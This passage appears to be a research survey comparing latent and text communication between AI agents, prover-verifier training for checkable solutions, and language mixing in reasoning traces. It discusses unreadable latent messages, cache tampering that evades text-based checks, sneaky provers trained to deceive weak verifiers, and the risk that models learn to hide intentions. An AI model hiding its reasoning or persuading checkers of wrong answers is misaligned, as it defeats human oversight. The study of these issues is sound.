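Interlat was tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and has 20 steps to finish a task. The main text baseline was an actor fine-tuned to follow written plans. Another fine-tuned actor received no plan. Each cell below gives the success rate on familiar tasks, then on unfamiliar ones.

| Actor | Hidden states | Written plan | No plan |
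|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 61.2%, 57.5% | 57.9%, 50.8% | 57.1%, 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5%, 65.4% | 67.1%, 64.9% | 65.7%, 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7%, 70.9% | 69.4%, 70.8% | 67.2%, 70.3% |

Hidden states scored higher in all six comparisons, though by half a point or less for the two larger models on unfamiliar tasks. The written plans helped by only about 2 points at most, so these chores leave little room for any message to improve the results. The latent actor's training was also more elaborate and used the text as well as the hidden states, since the actor learned both to do the task and to match the predictions a model makes when it reads the plan in words.

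On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was higher with the written plan (38.4%) than with hidden states (36.9%). Hidden states did better only on the hardest level, with 15.8% against 15.1%. The developers suggest that hidden states keep several lines of reasoning open when a problem is difficult, but a 0.7-point difference is weak evidence for that.

Cache-to-Cache has a larger advantage over text, but the text baseline is weaker. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In the text condition, the other model wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. Neither model was trained for this exchange, whereas the networks that join the caches were trained on 500,000 examples. Cache-to-Cache beat text by an average of 5.4, 4.2 and 3.1 points with three partner models.

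For the partner with the 5.4-point lead, a small Qwen2.5 model, the researchers also ran controls that help to explain the result:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Text from the partner, no training | 42.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache with the partner | 48.0% |

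Fine-tuning the receiver alone brought it almost level with the pair of models that exchanged text. Connecting the receiver to a copy of itself, which added no new knowledge, produced 3.8 points of the 5.4-point lead over text. Only the remaining 1.5 points or so required a different model. The trained connection clearly improved the receiver, but most of its advantage over text can't come from another model's knowledge.

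LatentMAS avoids this problem because neither its latent agents nor its text agents had extra training. Zou and colleagues gave both groups the same roles and compared them on nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report that the latent agents did 2.8% better on average when the agents worked in sequence. Across the 24 sequential comparisons with Qwen3 models, LatentMAS scored about 1.5 percentage points higher on average, with four small losses and two ties. The largest gains were on programming, at 5.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model on one test and 5.4 for the 14-billion model on another. Several other gains were 3.3 or 3.4 points on the AIME competition, which amounts to one problem out of 30. The researchers also tried between 0 and 80 hidden steps per agent and chose a range that worked well, while the text agents had no directly comparable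 setting to adjust.

In a later test, CIPHER was not consistently better or worse than text. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary written debate on eight question sets, with no training for either. CIPHER's average score was 0.3 points higher with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.2 points higher with a 1.5-billion Qwen model and 0.5 points lower with a 3-billion Llama model.

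### Does the receiver use the message?

Cheng and colleagues, whose cache swaps made almost no difference on medical exam questions, also tested LatentMAS on a task the receiver could not solve without the sender. They showed four pairs of nonsense words only to the sender, then asked the receiver which word was paired with a given one. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's cache contained an irrelevant list, accuracy fell to between 23% and 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. When the receiver got the cache from a different question, 64% of its answers matched what that cache implied, which shows that it was using the cache's contents even when they were misleading.

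So a relayed cache can carry specific facts. Text can too: the receiver also scored 100% when the researchers wrote the pairs into its prompt. They included that condition to check that the task was possible, not to compare the two channels. But Mistral-Nemo-12B answered at least 499 of 500 questions correctly from text and only 84% to 86% from the cache, so the relay lost something that text preserved. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model couldn't use the relayed cache at all.

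The results were very different on standard tests, where the receiver can solve the problem alone. Across seven combinations of test and Qwen3 model, swapping in the cache from another question lowered LatentMAS's accuracy by 1.5 points in one case and changed it by less than half a point in the others. The receiver therefore gained little from the sender's work on the particular question, and LatentMAS's small lead over text on such tests probably doesn't come from a richer account of the problem. One possible explanation is that long written messages sometimes distract or mislead the next agent, so replacing them helps even if the replacement carries little information.

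Zhang and Emu tested whether a separate sender is necessary by letting the receiver generate its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference small enough to be chance. On harder problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message, but that test had only 40 problems, and the plausible range for the difference is 2.5 to 20 points.

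Cache-to-Cache failed the test with private word pairs. Cheng and colleagues used the published version that connects a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to Qwen3-8B. The receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with a cache from another question. The system's networks had learned to combine two readings of the same text, but the test required them to deliver facts that the receiver had never seen. The gains on ordinary questions still stand, but this result suggests that they come from something other than the transfer of facts. That fits the finding that pairing the receiver with a copy of itself worked nearly as well as pairing it with another model.

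A third system, KVComm, passes on the cache from only some of the sender's layers. Cheng and colleagues tested a version that sent 11 of 36 layers, and the receiver scored about 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. The amount of data in a cache is therefore a poor guide to how much the cache helps the receiver.

Interlat's messages pass the swap test on ordinary tasks. Giving the actor a message from a different task lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 10.5 points, to about the level it reached with no message. But the actor was trained partly on mismatched messages and rewarded for responding to them differently. The drop is good evidence that the actor uses the content of messages, but weaker evidence that the content adds that many points, since an actor fine-tuned without any plan did better than the Interlat actor did with the wrong message.

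### Where the time goes

The speed gains are much clearer. Fu and colleagues broke down the running time for one pair of small models on a general knowledge test. With text, a question took 1,596 milliseconds on average, including 1,312 for the sender to write an 80-token message. Cache-to-Cache replaced this step with combining caches, which took 90 milliseconds, and the total fell to 445 milliseconds.

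Nearly all the time saved comes from the sender not writing text. The receiver also avoids reading it, but that saves only 5 milliseconds: it took 32 milliseconds to read the question with the message and 27 to read the question alone. The average speedups for the three partners were 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 times. The last involved a model that tended to ignore its instructions and write at great length, so that speedup reflects the model's behavior more than the slowness of text in general.

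LatentMAS saves time in the same way. On AIME 2024, four text agents based on Qwen3-8B produced 38,596 tokens per problem, and the run took 2,808 seconds. LatentMAS produced 8,953 tokens and took 688 seconds. Its tokens all come from the last agent, which still reasons in text. The earlier agents each replace thousands of tokens with a few dozen hidden steps. Across all the sequential tests, LatentMAS ran four times as fast as the text agents and produced 71% fewer tokens.

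The text agents used several times as much computation as LatentMAS and still scored slightly lower on average, so the gap would probably have been wider at equal compute. But the text agents had no reason to be brief. Agents instructed or trained to send 50 useful words might save much of the time without losing accuracy, and Zou and colleagues did not include such agents. Their result therefore reflects the length of the messages as well as the use of readable text.

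Interlat's headline speedup of 24 times is measured against its own full-length latent messages, not against text. A full-length message took 9.19 seconds to produce, because the sender has to write the whole plan in words to generate the hidden states, while a message of eight hidden states took 0.39 seconds. Training the sender to produce the eight states directly cut the time further, to 0.20 seconds. With those messages, the 7-billion-parameter actor succeeded on 66.4% of familiar tasks and 60.5% of unfamiliar ones. It did worse on both than with the written plan, and no better overall than the actor that received no plan, which scored 65.7% and 62.7%.

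### Messages that are partly text

HyLaT divides each message between hidden states and text. An agent first produces six hidden states in place of a written explanation, then writes its answer in a few words. Other agents receive both parts and reply in the same form.

In the first stage of training, a single model learns to answer each question both with a written explanation and with six hidden states in its place. In the hidden-state version, it also learns to bring its internal state just before the answer closer to the one it has at that point in the written version, so the six vectors come to have roughly the same effect as the explanation. In the second stage, pairs of agents practise exchanging these mixed messages.

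Mou and colleagues trained two other systems on the same data, one that communicates only in text and one that uses only hidden states until the last round, when its agents have to write an answer. Three agents debated each question for two rounds. The questions came from five sets in the training mix and three outside it.

| Model | Text only | Hidden states until the last round | Hidden states and short text |
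|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 55.8% | 54.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.1% | 69.2% | 70.2% |

This is the fairest comparison with text among these systems. Text agents were sometimes slightly more accurate and sometimes slightly less, but they used far more tokens and time. With the 1-billion-parameter model, they used 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds per question, compared with 72 tokens and 1.5 seconds for the hybrid agents and 57 tokens and 0.7 seconds for the purely latent ones. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the text agents took 12.8 seconds and the hybrid agents 2.5.

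The two systems trained on the same data but may not have learned equally well from it. On one set of common-sense questions, the 3-billion-parameter text agents scored 72.2% after training, below the 73.7% of a single untrained model, while the hybrid scored 78.7%. Learning to write out the supplied explanations may have held the text agents back. The comparison also didn't include agents trained to exchange only short written answers, so it doesn't measure how much the six hidden states add to what a few words would have achieved alone.

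Mou and colleagues argue that people can't check or steer the messages in purely latent systems because they can't read them, and that agents that use ordinary text can't take part in the conversation. Most of these systems also pass messages in one direction along a fixed chain, whereas a discussion requires agents to answer each other over several rounds. When Mou and colleagues adapted LatentMAS to a two-round debate, it averaged 38% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, against 49% for untrained text agents, and 9% with the Qwen model, against 53%. They caution that their adaptation may not represent LatentMAS fairly.

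Mou and colleagues also removed the text from HyLaT's earlier rounds without retraining it. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 50.3%, and 6% of the answers came out in the wrong format. They conclude that the short texts keep the agents' understanding on track from one round to the next. But much of the fall must come from the lack of retraining, because agents trained to do without text in those rounds scored 56.2%, only 1.6 points lower than with text, and made no format errors.

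Someone monitoring the hybrid can read what each agent concluded in each round, but not why. In an analysis of the model's attention (which parts of its input it draws on most), the hidden states in the second round drew mainly on the other agent's hidden states from the first. Liu warns that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with a cache sent alongside it. He recommends that hybrid systems link the two parts cryptographically, so that nobody can alter one without the other. That would protect the message in transit, but it wouldn't show that the hidden part agrees with the text.

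### Results across model sizes

Zou and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the advantage of latent communication to grow with model size. They calculate that one hidden step can express as much as 236 tokens in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 377 in the 8-billion model and 471 in the 14-billion model. The calculation treats each coordinate of the hidden state as able to take one of three meaningful values independently, and larger models have wider hidden states, so the figures rise. The accuracy results show no such growth. On the six tests given to all three models with agents working in sequence, LatentMAS beat text by an average of 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.1 at 8 billion and 1.7 at 14 billion.

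Interlat's lead on familiar tasks was 3.3 points with both the 0.5-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. On unfamiliar tasks, its lead fell from 6.7 points with the smaller model to 0.5 with the larger one.

Fu and colleagues found that with Cache-to-Cache, the receiver's gains grew faster with the partner's size than they did when the models communicated through text. Larger receivers gained less because their knowledge already overlapped more with the partner's. In this experiment, the networks used to transfer the cache had been trained on practice questions for the same kind of test, while the pairs communicating in text had not. Gains through the cache may therefore have grown faster partly because trained networks make better use of a strong partner.

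HyLaT is the only system whose results clearly shift in favour of hidden states as the model gets larger. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the hybrid scored 0.6 points below text and the purely latent agents 2.2 points below. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the hybrid scored 2.1 points above text and the purely latent agents 1.2 points above. Text still beat the hybrid on the three question sets outside the training mix, but its lead narrowed from 2.3 points to 0.6. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the experiments with Interlat, Cache-to-Cache, LatentMAS and HyLaT all used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

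## Solutions written so that a weaker checker can follow them

A solution written in ordinary words can still be very hard to check. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI found this when they trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. When they also trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, it got fewer problems right. They called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

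### Where the term comes from

The tax metaphor comes from research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separated three costs of this work: worse performance, spending on development and a later release. He noted that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative. His essay didn't discuss legibility.

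Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to making solutions readable in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They count a solution as legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, even if it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

### The prover-verifier game

The method builds on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that the answer to a question is yes. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

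In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover was rewarded when the verifier answered yes, even if there was no plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

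Anil and colleagues proved that the prover-verifier game produces a complete and sound verifier when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it knows which problem it will face. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier already knows the problem when it chooses a strategy, it can choose to give the right answer and never learn to check anything.

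Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to mathematics problems, where the prover has to find an answer as well as defend it. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for that solution, from 0 to 1. If h is the helpful prover and s is any prover from the same family of models, the two conditions are:

Completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x

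Soundness: if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0, for every x and every s

Real networks never fully meet these conditions, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that could withstand a limited set of attacks.

Each training round has two phases. In the first, the verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. In the second, one large model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly when it plays the helpful prover, and for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly when it plays the sneaky prover. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's data changes.

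The prover's reward R depends on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role:

R = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role

R = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A correct solution from the helpful prover therefore earns −1 if it is less convincing than average, just as a wrong one would. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles without checking the mathematics.

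OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave the father's age as 75. A reader can catch that error only by going back to the question.

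### Results on school mathematics

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The problems came from GSM8K and a set of 100,000 synthetic ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same starting model by rewarding only correct answers.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 80% for the prover trained only for correctness and 60% for the prover trained for checkability, a gap of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that training for checkability improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness, so the starting model must have scored around 40%.

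The prover trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions as it started solving each problem in several ways. Later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, as has also happened with some newer models trained only on outcomes. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They dropped four participants who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the checkable prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as those of the starting model.

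This is good evidence that training against a small model can keep text readable for people. The study used only problems for which the researchers could collect both correct and incorrect solutions, which excluded up to a third of the problems in each round. The judgements therefore provide little evidence about problems that the model always or never solved. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

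### How much of the gap is due to legibility

Two features of the experiment probably made the loss in accuracy from training for readable solutions look larger than it needed to be. The prover trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions, so it used more computation per problem than the helpful prover. The helpful prover also shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because the shared weights were also learning to produce wrong answers. A developer who only wanted readable solutions would not need to train the same weights to deceive.

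The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. The researchers say they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fuller comparison would plot accuracy against human judgement throughout both runs to show how accurate each method is at the same level of legibility.

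The most important problem is that the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. People usually do rough work first and write the proof afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement may therefore be too pessimistic, and suggest training a second model to turn rough reasoning into a readable proof. They also worry that direct pressure on the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions.

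The prover was also limited to one message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) argues that Anil and colleagues' original protocol has limited formal strength. Kirchner and colleagues expect training to need far less data if the verifier and prover can exchange several messages. Some of the accuracy may be lost because the prover has to satisfy a checker that can't ask about an unclear step.

The tax could look too small on GSM8K because its problems are fairly easy and have standard solutions, which a model can explain in a few sentences. A harder problem might have no short solution that a weak checker could follow.

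### The size of the verifier

Training went much the same with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it failed in two ways outside that range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover's accuracy and legibility were poor. In one sample, the prover answered a question about Shawna's father with long runs of phrases such as "Let us introduce some useful notations", started counting in dollars and arrived at 385. The verifier may have been too weak to check even simple mathematics, which would have let the prover score highly with text that only resembled an explanation.

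When the verifier was as large as the prover, training produced solutions that were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A strong verifier may also give the prover less reason to write simply, because it can follow text that a person cannot.

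The researchers tuned the mix of training data for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and reused that mix for the other verifiers, so better settings might widen the range. They varied the verifier's size but not the prover's, so the results don't show whether a larger prover would lose more accuracy by making its solutions checkable.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, to get correct answers. They then froze it and trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. A sneaky translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

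This split required a new definition of completeness. Kim and Lee object that the original definition mixes checkability with correctness, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. In their version, the verifier must accept correct solutions but need not accept incorrect ones. The translator must also be "faithful", meaning that its final answer matches the solver's.

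| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 chat model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator scored 0.1 points below the solver, a difference of about one problem, while the version of the original game scored almost 35 points below it. Kim and Lee conclude that separating solving from translating removes the legibility tax.

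The translator was almost exactly as accurate as the solver because its prompt contained the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. It matched the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, which shows that it copied reliably, but not that it could turn hard-to-follow reasoning into a sound argument. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to argue for those answers too.

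The reward does little to discourage persuasive defences of wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, a more convincing proof than average earns the translator a penalty instead of a reward. But with four attempts per problem, that penalty can't exceed about 1.7 points, while a less convincing proof than average always loses 2. The translator therefore still scores higher with an above-average proof of a wrong answer than with a below-average one.

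Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers. They say that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but in one of their examples the translation is harder to check than the original. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver writes that 3 × 42 = 126 and that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

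The example also suggests that the solver's text was already readable before translation. If that was typical, the experiment didn't test whether a translator can clarify unintelligible solutions like those from the prover OpenAI trained only for correctness.

Even a very clear translation may not show how the solver found its answer, because the translator could replace a lucky guess or a flawed argument with a valid proof of the same answer. That proof is enough for checking the answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the solver reasons safely or reliably. The solver can in effect reason in any form, since only the final message has to be readable, so the result doesn't measure how requiring readable reasoning affects performance.

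Translation also takes extra computation. If the translation is about as long as the solution, the system writes twice as many tokens, which is roughly a 100% tax by Leike's measure. A developer could reduce this by translating only the answers that someone wants to check. Translating a tenth of them would reduce the tax to about 10%.

The 22.3% score is a poor substitute for a result from the original experiment. Kim and Lee used much less capable models, different training algorithms for both players and a rescaled reward, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score from the verifier. Their checkable prover's accuracy gain over its starting model was about a quarter of the solver's, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

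They also point out that the prover in the original game couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of the tax. To help settle the question, researchers could test a single prover that writes private rough work and then a proof, with rewards for checkability applied only to the proof. If it matched the solver, a separate translator would be unnecessary.

### Training reasoning that another model can continue

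A comparison of existing models suggests a possible trade-off between accuracy and legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested how well weaker models could continue 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to the weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for usefulness and tied for third in accuracy, at 70%. The 12 models differ in size, data and training, so the correlation can't show that legibility lowers accuracy. The study also leaves open whether any trade-off is inevitable or arises because developers haven't trained for legibility.

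Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) did train for something close to it in *Beyond Correctness*. They cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave the first part to a smaller model to finish. The first model earned one reward for its own correct answer and another if the smaller model also got the answer right. The comparison model had the same starting weights and training problems, but without the second reward.

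| Model and test | Correctness reward only | With added reward for the smaller model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA (science) | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 45.0% |

With the Qwen model, the added reward raised accuracy on all five tests, so the tax was negative. Each training step used about 7% more compute, but the model needed fewer steps. It reached 76.2% on MATH-500 with 43% of the compute the correctness-only model needed for the same score. The gain in final accuracy on MATH-500 is less certain, because another table in the paper lists the correctness-only score as 76.8%.

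With the Llama model, the same method lowered the score by 5 points when the model answered once. But when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, the model trained with this method scored 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for the correctness-only model.

The choice of smaller model also mattered. A Qwen model trained with a small Llama model as its reader scored 74.0% on MATH-500, below the correctness-only result. When the reader was one of two small Qwen models instead, the scores were 77.0% and 77.6%. Part of the benefit may come from writing in a way that suits a closely related model. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues did not test whether people found the reasoning clearer.

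Using several readers might reduce this dependence on one model. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a similar method in which a pool of models continues the reasoning, and reports higher accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks. The method also includes supervised training aimed at correct answers, which could explain some or all of that gain.

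## Reasoning held to one human language

A reasoning trace can be hard to follow because it keeps changing language. Two early Chinese reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek's R1, often slipped English words into Chinese solutions and sometimes switched to English altogether. A developer can discourage this during training or block it while the model is running. Any accuracy lost as a result is a mild form of legibility tax, since both languages are already readable and the restriction is for readers who know only one of them.

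### Why training on outcomes leads to mixing

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

A = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, if solutions that switch languages are right more often, the model learns to switch more, because the reward includes no penalty for switching.

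Which languages a model mixes probably depends on its pretraining. R1's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) suggests is why R1 mixes languages.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, used a Chinese translation of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, to compare models from successive stages of training. A pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters mixed languages on 14.8% of the problems. The rate was 8.8% for the version trained to follow instructions, largely on single-language examples that people had approved. QwQ-32B-Preview, which also had outcome-based training, mixed languages on 77.4% of the problems and switched about seven times per problem, though only about 4% of its tokens were in English.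 Li and colleagues call their conclusion about outcome-based training preliminary because the models differ in several stages of training.

They also followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through its training. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. In the first 800 steps, mixed responses scored 14 to 26 points higher than single-language ones, which fits the explanation based on GRPO. At step 1,200 they scored 6 points lower, yet the mixing continued to spread. (The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have been judged on as few as 64 responses.)

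Many of the switches look sensible. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word takes one token, while the two Chinese equivalents take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it switched languages completely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

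*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that language mixing generally increased with problem difficulty across twelve models. This makes it misleading to compare the accuracy of mixed and unmixed reasoning traces, since mixed traces may contain more errors because the problems were harder. To learn whether mixing helps, an experimenter has to prevent it and measure the change in accuracy.

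### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek discouraged mixing by adding a second reward, equal to the share of words in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

A 500-word Chinese trace with 20 English words would score 0.96. If some answers in a group are right and others wrong, a difference of 0.04 is small compared with the reward for being right. But if all the answers are right, or all wrong, only the language score distinguishes them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns even small differences in that score into a strong training signal. The language reward only counts words, so it does not prevent the garbled text that appears in some of R1's traces.

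To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek-AI took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output and gave it reinforcement learning with and without the reward. Language consistency fell steadily over about 5,000 steps without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well on the AIME mathematics problems, but the version with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek-AI published these results as curves, without exact scores. It kept the reward because people prefer readable output.

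This design lets the model adapt to the rule, but the test was mild. Even the unrestricted version kept roughly 85% or more of its words in the target language, and it had started by imitating R1, which DeepSeek had already trained to keep its language consistent. With only one run of each version, a small difference could also be due to chance.

### Blocking one language while the model reasons

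Li and colleagues instead restricted what the model could write, without changing its weights. They used constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step, so the model has to choose among the rest. They blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts but still allowed mathematical notation.

Holding reasoning to one language lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to 85.0%, or 28 fewer correct answers out of 500. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). If the test was two-sided, that p-value implies that about 80 answers changed, with around 54 going from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

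On Gaokao Cloze, however, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese than when it was free to mix languages. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on this kind of problem but habitually switches to English.

They then tried to separate useful switches from harmful ones. At points where the model switched languages, or was close to doing so, they generated the rest of the solution with and without the switch. Across 2,670 such points in the Gaokao problems, the switch made no difference to whether the final answer was right in about 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and did the reverse in 10%.

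Using these labels, they trained a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's hidden states whether a switch will help. The probe could then block or force switches while the model solved new problems. Adding the probe raised accuracy by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 points on MATH500, compared with the model switching without it. Both figures are averages over five splits of the problems into training and test sets. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so the gain there is less than one extra correct answer per test. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that well-chosen mixing beats a single language.

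### Is mixing useful, or is the model just better at English?

A bilingual model might gain from combining two languages, or it might be switching to the one it reasons in better. If combining them helps, mixed traces should outperform traces in either language alone.

When QwQ-32B-Preview received the MATH500 problems in English, it reasoned almost entirely in English and scored 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for reasoning only in Chinese and 90.6% for reasoning that mixed the two languages. Mixing therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between Chinese and English. On the Gaokao problems, which were written in Chinese, the model did best in Chinese alone. In both cases it did best in the language the problems were originally written in, perhaps partly because translation made some of them harder to understand.

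Wang and colleagues tested the effect of language skill more broadly. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models trained on R1's output, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. In each puzzle, some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the model has to work out which is which. They restricted the script the models could use while reasoning but left the final answer unrestricted. The table gives average accuracy for the three models.

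| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin letters only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |

Reasoning in the puzzle's own script lowered accuracy by at most about one point for English, French and Chinese, but by 30 points for Hindi. Restricting the models to Latin letters raised their accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 24 points compared with no restriction. A developer who reads only English could therefore have made the reasoning both more readable and more accurate by requiring Latin letters. Requiring Hindi script so that a user who reads only Hindi could follow the reasoning would have eliminated nearly all the accuracy. Without a restriction,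 the models did not choose the language in which they performed best.

Combining scripts rarely helped. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, models scored lower on average when allowed both Latin letters and Chinese characters than when allowed Latin letters alone. The main exception was Arabic script combined with Chinese characters, which averaged 50% on Arabic puzzles, mostly because one model scored 81%. Wang and colleagues controlled scripts instead of languages because many tokens occur in several languages. The Latin condition therefore allowed French or Spanish as well as English.

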